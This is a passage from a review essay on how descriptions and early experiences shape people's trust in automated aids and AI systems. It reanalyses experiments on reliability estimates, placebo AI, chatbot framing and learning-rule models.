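People with low expectations in the experiments probably didn't lack evidence about the system. An alarm in a laboratory keeps sounding whether or not people act on it, and distrust can even lead them to collect more evidence. On the simulated tractor, the group with low expectations checked the field far more often than the group with high expectations, and each look let them compare the system with what was really there. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences in use, so their low group presumably had about as many opportunities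 to see the automation succeed as the others. If its estimates stayed low anyway, a lack of evidence is unlikely to be the reason. That explanation is much more plausible for products that people can leave switched off, where a low expectation could have a larger effect than any these experiments measured.

### Seeing poor performance instead of hearing about it

People can also form low expectations by watching a system do badly. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, one of which is easy to compare because it used the same three percentages. In that experiment, students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each decision, they saw the right answer and then estimated the probability that the adviser's next classification would be correct. For the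 first 40 decisions, the adviser was right about 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. For the remaining 80, it was right 75% of the time for both, and nobody told them about the change.

Across this and two similar experiments, the students' estimates moved towards the adviser's actual reliability but lagged behind it and did not fully converge. So early experience can still affect later estimates even when people are given the correct answer every time and have to think about reliability after every decision. The lag is not evidence of an asymmetry, because it can keep estimates too high as well as too low. Strickland and colleagues' analysis also doesn't test whether failures count more than successes, because none of the seven learning models they compared had a separate setting for that.

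A minority of people may account for a lasting average error. One model clearly fitted best for 83% of the students. Among these students, between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition, were best described by a model in which they didn't learn at all. If a quarter of a low-expectation group kept answering 60% for ever while everyone else arrived at 75%, the group's average would settle at about 71%. The average alone would wrongly suggest that most members were slightly too pessimistic. A similar minority in a high-expectation group would hold its average at about 79%, so stubbornness alone doesn't make low expectations last longer than high ones.

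In one of the experiments, the students first heard that the adviser had been 90% reliable in the past, but the best-fitting model estimated their starting beliefs at between 77% and 84%. People may therefore discount a favourable figure before they have seen any errors, which would leave less for experience to correct. However, the model's estimates seem to partly reflect early experience with the adviser. In the experiment with the 90% and 60% advisers, neither group had heard any figure, but the model estimated their starting beliefs at 78% and 58%.

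The most direct evidence that bad first experiences last comes from *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024). Participants judged whether images contained more orange or more blue, with a recommendation from an automated aid each time. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for another. Trust started high in the first group and declined, as one would expect. Trust also declined in the second group, although the aid was improving.

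In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and this time trust increased. Rittenberg and colleagues concluded that trust is hard to regain once people have used an unreliable system, and that people should start using automation only when it is reliable enough.

The difference between starting at 50% and starting at 70% matters more than the 20 points suggest. There were only two possible answers, so a 50% reliable aid was no better than tossing a coin. These participants had also received no feedback on their accuracy. They could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with them, and agreement is a poor guide. If a person is right with probability c, the aid is right with probability r, and their errors are independent, then:

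Probability of agreement = c × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree in 50% of cases with an aid that is right half the time, in 58% with an aid that is right 70% of the time, and in 70% with a perfect aid. In the other 30% of cases, she would disagree with the perfect aid and have no way of knowing that she was wrong. Trust may have failed to recover partly because the improvement was hard to see. This can't be the whole explanation, because agreement should still have risen as the aid improved, yet trust fell.

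Two later experiments from the same laboratory complicate this case. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, presented the colour task as a survey of soil samples and told people that the aid was not always accurate. Participants gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer, so the researchers could count how often people switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. With 40 people in each group, trust did not change significantly in either direction. There was also no sign of a difference between people who had started with a perfect aid and those who had started with one no more accurate than a coin toss.

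Switching followed the aid's reliability to some extent. It tended to rise by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 trials in the improving group and to fall by about 3 points in the worsening group. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was. However, Holland and colleagues kept only 80 of the 139 people they recruited online, after removing everyone whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time. Those who remained were better at the task, and so better able to judge the aid, than the original group.

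Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then gave 80 people the correct answer after every trial. They expected this feedback to make trust follow reliability, but trust stayed roughly level in both groups. People who had started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout. By the last block, their aid was no better than chance and the other group's was perfect, yet there was still no sign that the gap in trust had closed.

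| | Correct answer shown? | Trust as the aid improved | Trust as the aid got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues, 50% and 100% | No | Fell, from a 50% start | Fell, from a high level |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, second experiment | No | Rose, from a 70% start | – |
| Holland and colleagues | No | No significant change | No significant change |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | Level, but lower | Level, but higher |

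The experiment with feedback is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that only low expectations last, because a good start seems to have had as lasting an effect as a bad one. Performance also followed the aid's reliability more closely among participants who had started with a perfect aid. Holland and Neyedli suggest that these participants had become less critical and kept following the aid as it got worse. If so, favourable first impressions can also persist despite a good deal of contrary evidence.

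The statistics behind this result are weaker than they look. The test of the difference in trust has 452 degrees of freedom, but a comparison between two groups totalling 80 people should have about 78. The analysis appears to have treated repeated ratings by the same person as ratings by different people. In the worst case, where each person's trust never varied between the six blocks, correcting this would divide the test statistic of 28.1 by six, giving about 4.7. The difference would still be significant, but with a p-value of around 0.03 instead of less than 0.001. The same problem makes the test for change over time less sensitive, because it counts stable differences between people as noise. The claim that trust stayed level is therefore less secure than the claim that the two groups differed.

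### From bad experiences to bad descriptions

Someone who had received 50 recommendations no better than a coin toss had good reason to distrust the aid, and her low opinion became wrong only because the aid improved. She then had to work out that the aid had changed, and she might reasonably have suspected that a run of good advice was luck. By contrast, the participants who heard that a 75% reliable system was 60% reliable started with a false description of a system that never changed, and they had no bad experiences of their own to weigh against its later performance.

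The colour experiments therefore make it plausible that an early low opinion can survive a long run of better performance. They can't show that one sentence from an experimenter has as much influence as 50 useless recommendations. If anything, a description should be easier to dismiss, since people can decide that its writer was mistaken. The experiments also measured trust, whereas the lasting effect in Barg-Walkow and Rogers was on perceived reliability. People may give an aid a low percentage for reliability without feeling much distrust.

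To compare low expectations formed from a description with those formed from experience, researchers would have to tell some people that a system is 60% reliable, let others watch it perform at 60%, and then give everyone the same 75% reliable version. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, set up the first half of such a comparison by conveying the reliability of warnings about fraudulent websites either in words or through use. Adding a second stage with the same reliability for everyone would show which kind of low expectation lasts longer. Groups first told or shown 90% would show whether high expectations fade faster, and a group told or shown 75% from the start would reveal any general tendency to underestimate the system.

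## The case that a description changes how the same output is judged

Suppose the truck alarm signals that a truck is full when the truck is only nine-tenths full. A manager who has heard that the alarm is excellent may count this as a good call, because the truck was nearly ready to go, while one who has heard that it is poor may count it as a false alarm. They would then remember the alarm's performance differently, even though they saw the same output.

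If this happens often, the two managers won't come to agree as they gain experience. A first impression matters less as cases accumulate, but a difference in how people count cases affects every new one. In its strongest form, this position holds that experience cannot correct a description, because the description has already shaped what the user takes the experience to show.

### How one record can leave two impressions

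The size of the disagreement depends on how much of the output is open to interpretation. If a user is sure about some cases and has to guess about the rest, then:

Perceived reliability = share clearly right + share doubtful × fraction of doubtful cases counted as right

If a system's output is clearly right in 60% of cases, clearly wrong in 20% and doubtful in 20%, someone who counts the doubtful cases as right will think it 80% reliable, and someone who counts them as wrong will think it 60% reliable. The 20-point gap will remain however many cases they see, unless they learn the right answer every time, which would leave no case doubtful.

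A mild bias wouldn't keep two people's opinions apart. Suppose people count doubtful cases in proportion to their current opinion. Someone who thinks the system is 80% reliable counts 80% of the doubtful cases as right. She then scores the system at 76% overall and lowers her opinion. Someone who starts at 60% scores it at 72% and raises hers. Both eventually reach 75%, though more slowly than if every case had been clear. The gap lasts only if people stay lenient or harsh even as their overall opinion changes.

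Users can also differ in which cases they notice. Someone who has heard that a program adjusts to her mistakes will watch for moments when it seems to do so, and may overlook the others. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what a person already believes.

A chatbot's replies also depend on what the user writes. A user who expects a caring listener may write more warmly and get a warmer reply. She would then be right to see the reply as warmer, and it would be accurate evidence for what she had heard about the chatbot.

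These effects pull judgements towards the description, but judgements can also move away from it. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) compares two competing psychological theories. According to assimilation theory, people adjust their perceptions to fit their expectations. According to contrast theory, people judge the difference between their expectations and the actual performance, so the same performance looks better after a low expectation than after a high one. An account that allows for both effects could explain almost any result unless it also predicts when each will occur.

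### Help from an AI that did not exist

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) looked for a placebo effect in software. In their first experiment, people unscrambled 20 words online. The researchers told one group that the program would choose easier words after mistakes and harder ones after correct answers. They told another that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and adjust the difficulty to their stress. They told a control group that nothing would adapt. The program did not adapt for any group, and all three worked through the same words in random order.

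The analysis covered 255 people. Those who believed that the program responded to their mistakes gave higher ratings than the control group did, both to their expected performance before the task and to their actual performance after it. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. Ratings fell by similar amounts in every group, from an average of 4.1 before the task to 2.9 after it on a seven-point scale. The data favoured, by about 15 to 1, a model in which the gaps between groups stayed constant over one in which they changed. This is better evidence that the gaps persisted than a nonsignificant test would be. However, before the task, people predicted how well they would do compared with the other groups, whose results they never saw. If they still had that comparison in mind afterwards, solving puzzles couldn't have shown them that they were wrong.

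Participants' beliefs about what they had seen are more revealing. Kosch and colleagues asked them to rate, on scales from 5 to 35, how much the puzzles had adapted to their performance and to their stress.

| What people had heard | Perceived adaptation to performance | Perceived adaptation to stress |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing adapts | 17.4 | 15.1 |
| The program responds to mistakes | 23.5 | 16.6 |
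| An AI reads stress through the webcam | 21.3 | 19.1 |

Each description most strongly increased people's belief in the kind of adaptation it described. People who were told that the system adapted to their mistakes could have checked whether an easier word followed each mistake. Kosch and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias sustained the belief, although they did not test this.

The random order may have done more to sustain belief in the adaptation than they allow. The words had three to eight letters, and the longer ones were meant to be harder. If people mostly failed on long words, the next word would usually have been shorter by chance, and a longer word would usually have followed a very short one. The sequence would have looked much like the promised adaptation, so people needed to overlook very little to keep believing in it.

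In a second experiment, 75 people each attempted 40 puzzles with the webcam AI supposedly on and 40 with it supposedly off. They expected to solve about 24 with the AI and 21 without it, but solved about 24 either way. Their ratings of their own performance, averaged over before and after use, were 4.3 with the AI and 2.9 without it. The data again favoured a constant gap, by 5 to 1. But the standardised effect size fell from 0.64 before use to 0.45 afterwards, so the effect may have faded somewhat.

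These experiments compared an imaginary AI with no AI at all. They show that people can keep believing an AI helped them when they received no help. They do not show what happens when one group hears that an AI is good and another hears that it is bad.

### Bad descriptions that people did not believe

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, made that comparison. They told 31 people that an AI had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. They told 33 others that it was unreliable and risky, and that it had worsened performance and increased stress. Everyone wore electrodes on one hand, which supposedly let the AI measure their stress and adjust the task. A letter flashed on the screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants chose which of two letters it had been. They did this 200 times with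 the AI supposedly on and 200 times with it off, but there was again no AI.

Both groups expected the AI to help. Participants estimated their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it, averaged over the questionnaires before and after the task. Their actual accuracy was 90.1% with the supposed AI and 89.4% without it, a difference of about one and a half letters in 200. They also responded about 7 milliseconds faster when they thought the AI was on. Kloft and colleagues conclude that people expect AI to improve their performance whatever the description says, which they call the AI performance bias.

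The data are more compatible with an effect of the description than this conclusion suggests. On the seven-point question about overall performance with the AI, the group with the negative description answered about 0.46 points lower, with a 95% interval from 1.0 lower to 0.06 higher. (These figures double the published coefficient, because the analysis coded the two descriptions as 1 and −1.) After the task, this group also gave lower average answers to all eight statements about the task and the AI. Only the difference on whether the AI had made the task easier (3.4 against 4.2) was clear by the researchers' own standard. Because the same people answered every question, eight differences in one direction are much weaker evidence than eight separate results. Still, a small lasting effect would produce results much like these in a sample of 64.

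Some people may not have taken in the warning. In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues gave everyone the negative description and analysed the answers of 90 people. All of them took a quiz about the text, but only about half had to answer every question correctly before they could continue. Those who could continue whatever they answered expected about 20 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI than without it. Those who had to pass the quiz expected only about 3 more, although they still thought the AI would make them somewhat faster. Participants said that the AI would get in the way in only 13 of the 180 written explanations of their answers.

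Mayer and colleagues had much less trouble lowering expectations, perhaps because an experimenter read their descriptions aloud, which made them harder to skim. Their unfavourable description was also easier to believe. It predicted that a prototype would make some errors, whereas Kloft and colleagues had to persuade people that an assistant made its users worse at their task. One participant wrote that AI models improve people's performance, so this one surely would too.

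Low expectations of an AI may last once people hold them, but a negative description doesn't reliably produce them.

### A chatbot that answers in kind

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a 2023 experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues in which 310 people tried a mental health chatbot. The researchers told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their well-being, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

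Afterwards, 88% of the people told that the chatbot was caring believed that it was, and 79% of those told that it had no motives thought it was neutral. The malicious description persuaded fewer people, 44% according to MIT News but 24% according to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023). Liu suggested that the warning had made people form their own opinion instead of accepting the description. People given the caring description also rated the chatbot's mental health advice more highly.

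People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more positively and got more positive answers, while people who thought it was manipulative had increasingly negative exchanges. According to Scientific American, this feedback loop did not occur with the rule-based program. The descriptions also had larger effects with the GPT-3 chatbot. This suggests that part of the difference came from what users wrote, not only from how they read the replies.

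The experiment is therefore good evidence that a description can be self-fulfilling, but weaker evidence that people judge identical output differently, because by the end of a session with the GPT-3 chatbot the groups were no longer reading the same output. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving finished conversations to new readers, telling some that the chatbot was caring and others that it was manipulative. If the two groups rated the same conversation differently, the description would have changed their judgement. Otherwise, the original users' ratings probably differed because their conversations did.

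A motive is also much harder to observe than an error. Half an hour of friendly text gives a user little evidence of whether a program cares or intends to sell something later, while a manager who finds that the alarm let an overloaded truck leave knows that it made an error.

### Toddlers and trained professionals

Khadpe and colleagues found the opposite, that a flattering description led to worse ratings. They asked people to plan a holiday with a supposed chatbot, and told them it was modelled on a trained professional travel assistant, a shrewd travel executive, an inexperienced teenager or a toddler. A control group got no comparison. The chatbot was really one of five customer-support workers, who did not know which description the user had seen. The first experiment had 140 participants, who answered on five-point scales.

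| | Professional or executive | Teenager or toddler |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability | 3.10 | 2.41 |
| Usability after use | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Willingness to go on using it | 3.42 | 4.25 |

Neither of the earlier positions predicts this reversal. If experience replaced the description, the two groups should have ended up level, and if low expectations lasted, the toddler and teenager group should have stayed lower. Khadpe and colleagues attribute the result to contrast, saying that people forgive mistakes less readily in a system they expected to be competent. But average usability ratings rose after use in both groups, by about 0.5 points after the flattering descriptions and 1.6 points after the unflattering ones. The main effect therefore seems to have been pleasant surprise rather than disappointment, which is understandable because the system described as a "toddler" booked flights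 as well as a human professional.

The description may also have changed the standard people applied in their ratings without changing what they thought the system had done. Four points out of five could mean "very easy to use, for a toddler". The answers about future use are harder to explain this way, because someone deciding whether to use a travel service again has little reason to make allowances for its supposed age.

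Khadpe and colleagues also counted the kinds of words in the conversations and found no significant differences between the groups. They infer that expectations, not the conversations, produced the difference in ratings. But word counts are a crude measure and can miss much about how smoothly a conversation went.

Descriptions that suggested warmth had different effects from those that suggested competence. People used more words with the "warm" agents (101 on average, against 82) and were more willing to cooperate with them. But the gap in how warm people thought the agents were shrank from 0.8 points before use to 0.1 afterwards, which was not significant. After use, people seem to have judged warmth almost entirely from their experience rather than the description.

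The benefit of low expectations came mostly from the most extreme description, which compared the agent to a toddler. In a second experiment with about 20 people per description, willingness to go on using the agent averaged 4.4 for the toddler and between 3.4 and 3.6 for the young student, the recent graduate and the trained professional. Companies are unlikely to exploit this because descriptions of low competence make people less interested in trying a system. In a third experiment, among 80 people who had only read a description, that interest averaged 1.5 for the low-competence descriptions and 3.0 for the high-competence ones.

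In an experiment by Michalco and colleagues, summarised by Kosch and colleagues, players who had seen good reviews of a video game rated it more highly if it lived up to them, but rated an unenjoyable game even lower than they otherwise would have. People may therefore adjust their judgement towards a description when the difference between it and their experience is small or hard to see (assimilation), and away from it when the difference is obvious (contrast). The fall of Madhavan and Wiegmann's "expert" luggage aid below the "novice" fits this rule, as does the result for the very capable toddler. But the rule comes from comparing quite different experiments, none of which varied how visible the difference was.

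### Labels for human and artificial advisers

A label can also name the kind of adviser. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, gave people advice on simulated medical X-rays and told them it came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was faultless at first, then included errors, then was faultless again. Trust and perceived reliability were highest for the expert, lower for the AI and lowest for the novice. Both fell after the errors and recovered later, and people were no less forgiving of the AI than of the humans.

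In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, a short reference entry, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues describe trust in AI as lower than trust in human experts from the start and through both failure and recovery. The perfect automation schema would instead predict that people trust the AI more at the start and lose more trust after it makes errors.

People's similar reactions to errors also count against the idea that a label changes how they read output. If it did, they should have excused the expert's errors more than the AI's, and the gap in trust should have widened after the errors. The label seems to have raised or lowered trust by a roughly fixed amount. An initial belief about the source would have much the same effect if the session was too short to correct it. The errors may also have been too obvious for anyone to excuse.

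Broader accounts of AI seem to do even less. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) had 280 Italians read about the history of AI, its technical abilities or, as a control, how to make tiramisu. The participants then imagined using AI systems in medicine, insurance and personal relationships. The text did not significantly affect their trust, but the area of use affected it a great deal. Their willingness to follow the AI's advice averaged 4.5 out of 7 after the technical text and 4.3 after the recipe. The standard errors put that difference between zero and about half a point, which rules out a large effect of the technical text.

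Nobody in this experiment used a system, so it can't show whether a description's effect lasts. Both texts were also about AI in general, and neither praised or criticised a product that the reader was about to try. A description has to change what people expect before it can change how they judge the output, and a general account of AI may not do that.

### How much the users could see

The main objection to this position is that most of its evidence comes from single sessions in which people could hardly tell how good the output was. Participants in the letter experiment scored about 180 out of 200, but afterwards they estimated their score at around 130. People who misjudge their own score by 50 letters can't be expected to notice that the AI contributed nothing. They did change their minds when they had some basis for judging. Before the task, they rated their expected speed with the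 AI at 62 on a scale where 50 meant no difference, and afterwards they rated their speed at 55.

*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) used a task where the result was much easier to see. Participants used a computer mouse that supposedly had AI support. The label raised their expectations but made no measurable difference to how they rated the mouse afterwards or how well they performed with it. The paper suggests that familiarity with mice may explain this. Immediate feedback could explain it equally well, because people can see whether the pointer has reached the target.

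| Task | What users could check | Effect of the description after use |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | Whether they had found the word, but not whether an AI had helped | About as large as before |
| Identifying flashed letters | Very little | Belief in greater accuracy remained; belief in greater speed mostly faded |
| Talking to a mental health chatbot | The tone and content of its replies, but not its motives | Still present |
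| Planning a holiday | Whether the agent found suitable flights and hotels | Reversed |
| Pointing with a mouse | Whether the pointer reached the target | None detected |

The pattern fits the objection, since descriptions kept influencing people's judgements when the evidence was ambiguous but stopped when people could see the results. However, the tasks differed in many other ways, so only an experiment that varied the feedback within one task could show whether feedback made the difference. It may not have, because a gap in trust persisted despite full feedback in Holland and Neyedli's colour task, although that gap came from early experience rather than a description.

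Ambiguous evidence also leaves two explanations open. The description may have changed how people read each output, or people may have learned little from the outputs and relied on the description when they filled out a questionnaire. Researchers could tell these apart by giving some people the description only after they had finished using the system. The description couldn't have affected what those people noticed, so any effect on their ratings would have to come from how they remembered the session or answered the questions. If people who heard the description beforehand showed a larger effect, the difference would measure how much it had changed their reading of the output. Kosch, Kloft, Khadpe and Pataranutaporn and their colleagues all gave the description first.

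Whether a description changes how people judge the same output matters for current language models, because users can often spot a clumsy sentence but not a plausible factual error. The gap in ratings between Morabito and colleagues' groups remained after three tasks. This could be because the description changed how participants read the output, or because they were still learning. Having the groups judge the same set of answers, some with obvious faults and some with hidden ones, would be more informative than another overall rating. If the description changed how people read the output, the groups should disagree most about the answers with hidden faults.

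## How much experience it takes to outweigh a description

If ten truckloads are enough to outweigh what a manager heard about the alarm, the description hardly matters after her first morning. If it takes a thousand, the description may still influence her when she leaves the job. Enough experience outweighs the description in both cases, but an experiment that ended after a hundred truckloads would show no effect in the first case and a lasting one in the second.

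Psychologists have proposed explicit rules for how people estimate reliability from a run of successes and failures. Each rule predicts how fast two groups with different expectations should come to agree. In the examples below, one group is told that an aid is 90% reliable, the other is told 60%, and both believe what they are told. The aid is right 75% of the time, and at first everyone finds out after each case whether it was right.

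### A description worth ten cases, or a hundred

The simplest rule treats the description as a batch of cases that the user has already seen. The size of the batch, S, is the prior strength. Someone who starts with an estimate m and then sees n cases arrives at:

Estimate = (S × m + successes) / (S + n)

With S = 10, a manager who hears 90% starts as if she had already seen the alarm be right nine times and wrong once. If the alarm is then right in 15 of 20 loadings, her estimate is (9 + 15)/30, or 80%. A manager who heard 60% would estimate (6 + 15)/30, or 70%. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model, and it is the correct way to learn about a success rate that never changes, provided S reflects how much weight the description should get.

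Both groups see the same successes on average, so these cancel out when one estimate is subtracted from the other:

Expected gap = 0.30 × S / (S + n)

The gap halves once people have seen as many cases as the description was worth (S), and it shrinks to a tenth of its original size after nine times that many. With S = 10, the gap is 15 points after 10 cases, 5 after 50 and 2.3 after 120. With S = 100, it is still 13.6 points after 120 cases.

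Most experiments give no indication of S, but it can be measured. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked people how likely an AI was to answer correctly, and how their estimate would change if its next answer turned out to be right, or wrong. Under the counting rule, the two hypothetical estimates differ by 1/(S + 1), so someone who starts at 70% and would move to 73% after a right answer or 64% after a wrong one has an S of about 10. They did not give different groups different descriptions, but asking the same questions right after a description would show how many cases it was worth.

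A low description would outlast a high one if people gave it more weight. They might discount praise because the seller has a reason to exaggerate, and see no similar reason to doubt criticism. Suppose people give the 90% description as much weight as 5 cases of experience, and the 60% description as much as 50. After 100 cases with the aid, the average estimate would be 75.7% in the group told 90% and 70% in the group told 60%. This looks much like the result Barg-Walkow and Rogers obtained over two and four days, and it requires no bias in how people learn from the aid.

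This requires a surprisingly strong prior. For the estimate of a group that was told 60% to stay 5 points too low, S has to be half the number of cases seen. If people saw 400 cases over four days, for example, one sentence would have to carry the same weight as 200 cases.

### Estimates that favour recent cases

The counting rule gives the first case as much weight as the latest. The delta rule instead corrects the estimate after each case by a fixed fraction of the surprise:

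New estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and α is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.05, a success raises an estimate of 90% to 90.5% and a failure lowers it to 85.5%. With each new case, the person's earlier beliefs, including those based on the description, lose 5% of their remaining weight, so the gap after n cases is 0.30 × (1 − α)ⁿ.

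| Cases seen | Counting rule, S = 10 | Counting rule, S = 100 | Delta rule, α = 0.05 | Delta rule, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.0 | 27.3 | 18.0 | 27.1 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 2.3 | 18.2 |
| 120 | 2.3 | 13.6 | under 0.1 | 9.0 |

The gaps are in percentage points. The first and third columns start out similar, so the two rules are hard to tell apart in a short experiment. Under the delta rule, a person's estimate also never settles on 75%, because every new result moves it. At a rate of 0.05, it typically varies by about 7 points in either direction. In small groups, that much noise could easily hide a real gap of 2 or 3 points.

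Strickland and colleagues tested these rules and several others against the estimates of all 240 students in the ship-classification experiments. A two-speed delta rule described the estimates best in seven of the eight conditions. Under this rule, a person keeps two estimates that start from the same point, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. She normally answers with the slow one. When the two differ by more than a threshold, usually around 30 points, she takes this as a sign that the adviser has changed and answers with the fast one.

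The average slow rate was between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the condition. At 0.04, a 30-point gap shrinks to 0.2 points after 120 cases, while at 0.01 it is still 9 points. The results from a single task are therefore consistent with the description's effect either fading soon or lasting the whole session. The fast rates were between 0.11 and 0.44. At 0.35, the gap falls below half a point after ten cases. Someone with two estimates could therefore seem to forget the description just after a surprising error, then be influenced by it again a few cases later.

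Individuals also differed widely around the average. Among the students whom one rule clearly fitted best, that rule was one of the two delta rules for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition, and the counting rule for at most 9%. Others seemed to recall single past cases, or to keep their estimate until they decided it was wrong and then change it abruptly. For someone who updates in this abrupt way, a description's influence might last unchanged for fifty cases and then disappear within two or three.

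These rules also differ in how long a bad spell should affect people's estimates. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, which supplied some of the data for that comparison, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) included an adviser that was right 90% of the time for 40 ships, then 70%, 50% or 30% of the time for another 40, and 90% again for the last 80. The bad spell still lowered people's estimates after the adviser had recovered.

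Each rule predicts some of this kind of lag. After the deepest drop, someone who counted all 160 cases equally, and whose starting belief of 90% carried the weight of ten cases, would end at 76%. Someone who followed the delta rule would end at 81% with a learning rate of 0.01 and at 88% with a rate of 0.04. Counting all cases equally therefore leads to the slowest recovery when a system improves, and a user who gives older cases less weight may end up better informed.

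Hutchinson and colleagues also found that people accepted more advice when they thought the adviser was more reliable than they were themselves. Behaviour can therefore converge long before beliefs do. Suppose people think they are right 65% of the time without help, and follow an aid only if they think it does better. With S = 10, the average estimate of a group that heard 60% passes 65% after six cases. From then on, an average member of either group would follow the aid, although the two groups' estimates are still 19 points apart when this begins. This may partly explain why Mayer and colleagues stopped detecting an effect on use within half an hour, while Barg-Walkow and Rogers found one on perceived reliability days later.

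### When a failure counts for more than a success

Both rules lead people towards the true 75%, whereas someone who counts each failure twice ends up at 60%. In the delta rule, the equivalent is a higher learning rate for failures than for successes, say 0.10 against 0.05. The estimate r then stops moving, on average, when the expected rises balance the expected falls:

0.75 × 0.05 × (1 − r) = 0.25 × 0.10 × r

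The solution is again r = 0.60, but the two groups take different paths to it.

| Cases seen | Average estimate after hearing 90% | Average estimate after hearing 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% |
| 10 | 76% | 60% |
| 50 | 61% | 60% |

The estimate of the group that starts high falls to the true value after about 11 cases and then keeps falling. A researcher who stopped the experiment at that point would conclude that experience had corrected the praise but not the criticism. Forty cases later, both groups' estimates would be too low by the same amount. The low group's estimate stays the same only because the figure it heard happens to be the one at which these learning rates settle.

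Unequal learning fits Barg-Walkow and Rogers' results only if the imbalance is mild. With rates as unequal as these, the group told that the system was 90% reliable should have ended up well below 75%, which Barg-Walkow and Rogers did not find. If failures counted only 1.25 times as much as successes, everyone would settle at about 71%.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) seems to provide direct evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do. Its 75 participants picked out which of two pictures they had seen earlier, saw a recommendation from an automated aid and then answered again. After each of 40 trials, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Trust fell by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points after a wrong recommendation and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 after a correct one, depending on the circumstances.

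But a delta rule with a single learning rate also predicts larger falls than rises in trust, because a failure is more surprising than a success to anyone whose estimate is above 50%. Trust averaged about 71 at the end of the session, and at that level the rule predicts that a fall will be about 2.4 times as large as a rise (71/29). Yang and colleagues' two like-for-like comparisons give ratios of 2.6 and 3.1, which leaves only a modest difference to attribute to extra sensitivity to failure. This calculation is rough, since a trust rating isn't a probability and its level varied during the session.

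Their results also show that some cases change trust more than others. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it led someone to correct a wrong first answer, and by 1.2 when that person had already been right. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led someone to abandon a correct answer, and by 3.7 when they ignored it. A skilled user seldom needs correction from a good aid, and so might take longer than a beginner to give up a low opinion of it.

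People can underestimate a system even when they haven't seen it fail. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* reports an experiment on loan decisions in which people who had received only correct recommendations rated the source's reliability at about 86%. Giving extra weight to failures can't explain this rating, because these people saw none. They may have started with a cautious belief and not yet seen enough cases to overcome it, or they may have been reluctant to choose the top of the scale.

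### Learning at half speed

Biswas and colleagues compared how fast people learn with the counting rule by having 240 people work with a simulated AI on three tasks. The AI was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order. After every trial, they saw the correct answer and then estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be right. On average, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the counting rule required given their own prior strength (a ratio of 0.52 in the main analysis).

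This result could mean one of two things for a description's effect. People may count each case as half a case, which has the same effect as doubling the prior strength. The gap then still closes, but more slowly. Or they may make only half of each revision the rule requires and never make up the rest, which leaves half the gap permanently.

| Cases seen | Gap under the full counting rule, S = 10 | If each case counts as half | If people make half of each revision |
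|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 17.5 |
| 120 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 16.2 |

Each of these tasks ended after ten cases, when the gap would differ by only 2.5 points between the two possibilities. After 120 cases, the gap would be about 4 points under one and about 16 under the other.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis by the same researchers, found that 67.3% of the estimates were identical to the one before. Among those that changed, the ratio to the counting rule's revision was 0.95, compared with 0.49 for all estimates. The average that suggested half-speed learning therefore came largely from combining answers that didn't move with answers that moved about as far as they should have.

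An answer that doesn't move need not mean a belief that doesn't move. Take someone who thinks in round tens, starts at 70% with a prior strength of 12 and sees three correct answers. Under the counting rule, her belief rises to 72.3%, 74.3% and 76%, but she reports 70%, 70% and 80%. A researcher would record two failures to learn followed by a leap of 10 points, when her belief had just risen by 1.7. Rounding thus makes the unmoved answers look too stubborn and the others look too responsive, so neither 0.49 nor 0.95 is a safe estimate of how fast people learn. Participants may also have grown tired of answering the same questions after all 30 trials, or thought a change of two points not worth reporting. (In Hutchinson and colleagues' experiments, the slider went back to 50% before each judgement, so it took as much effort to repeat an answer as to change it.)

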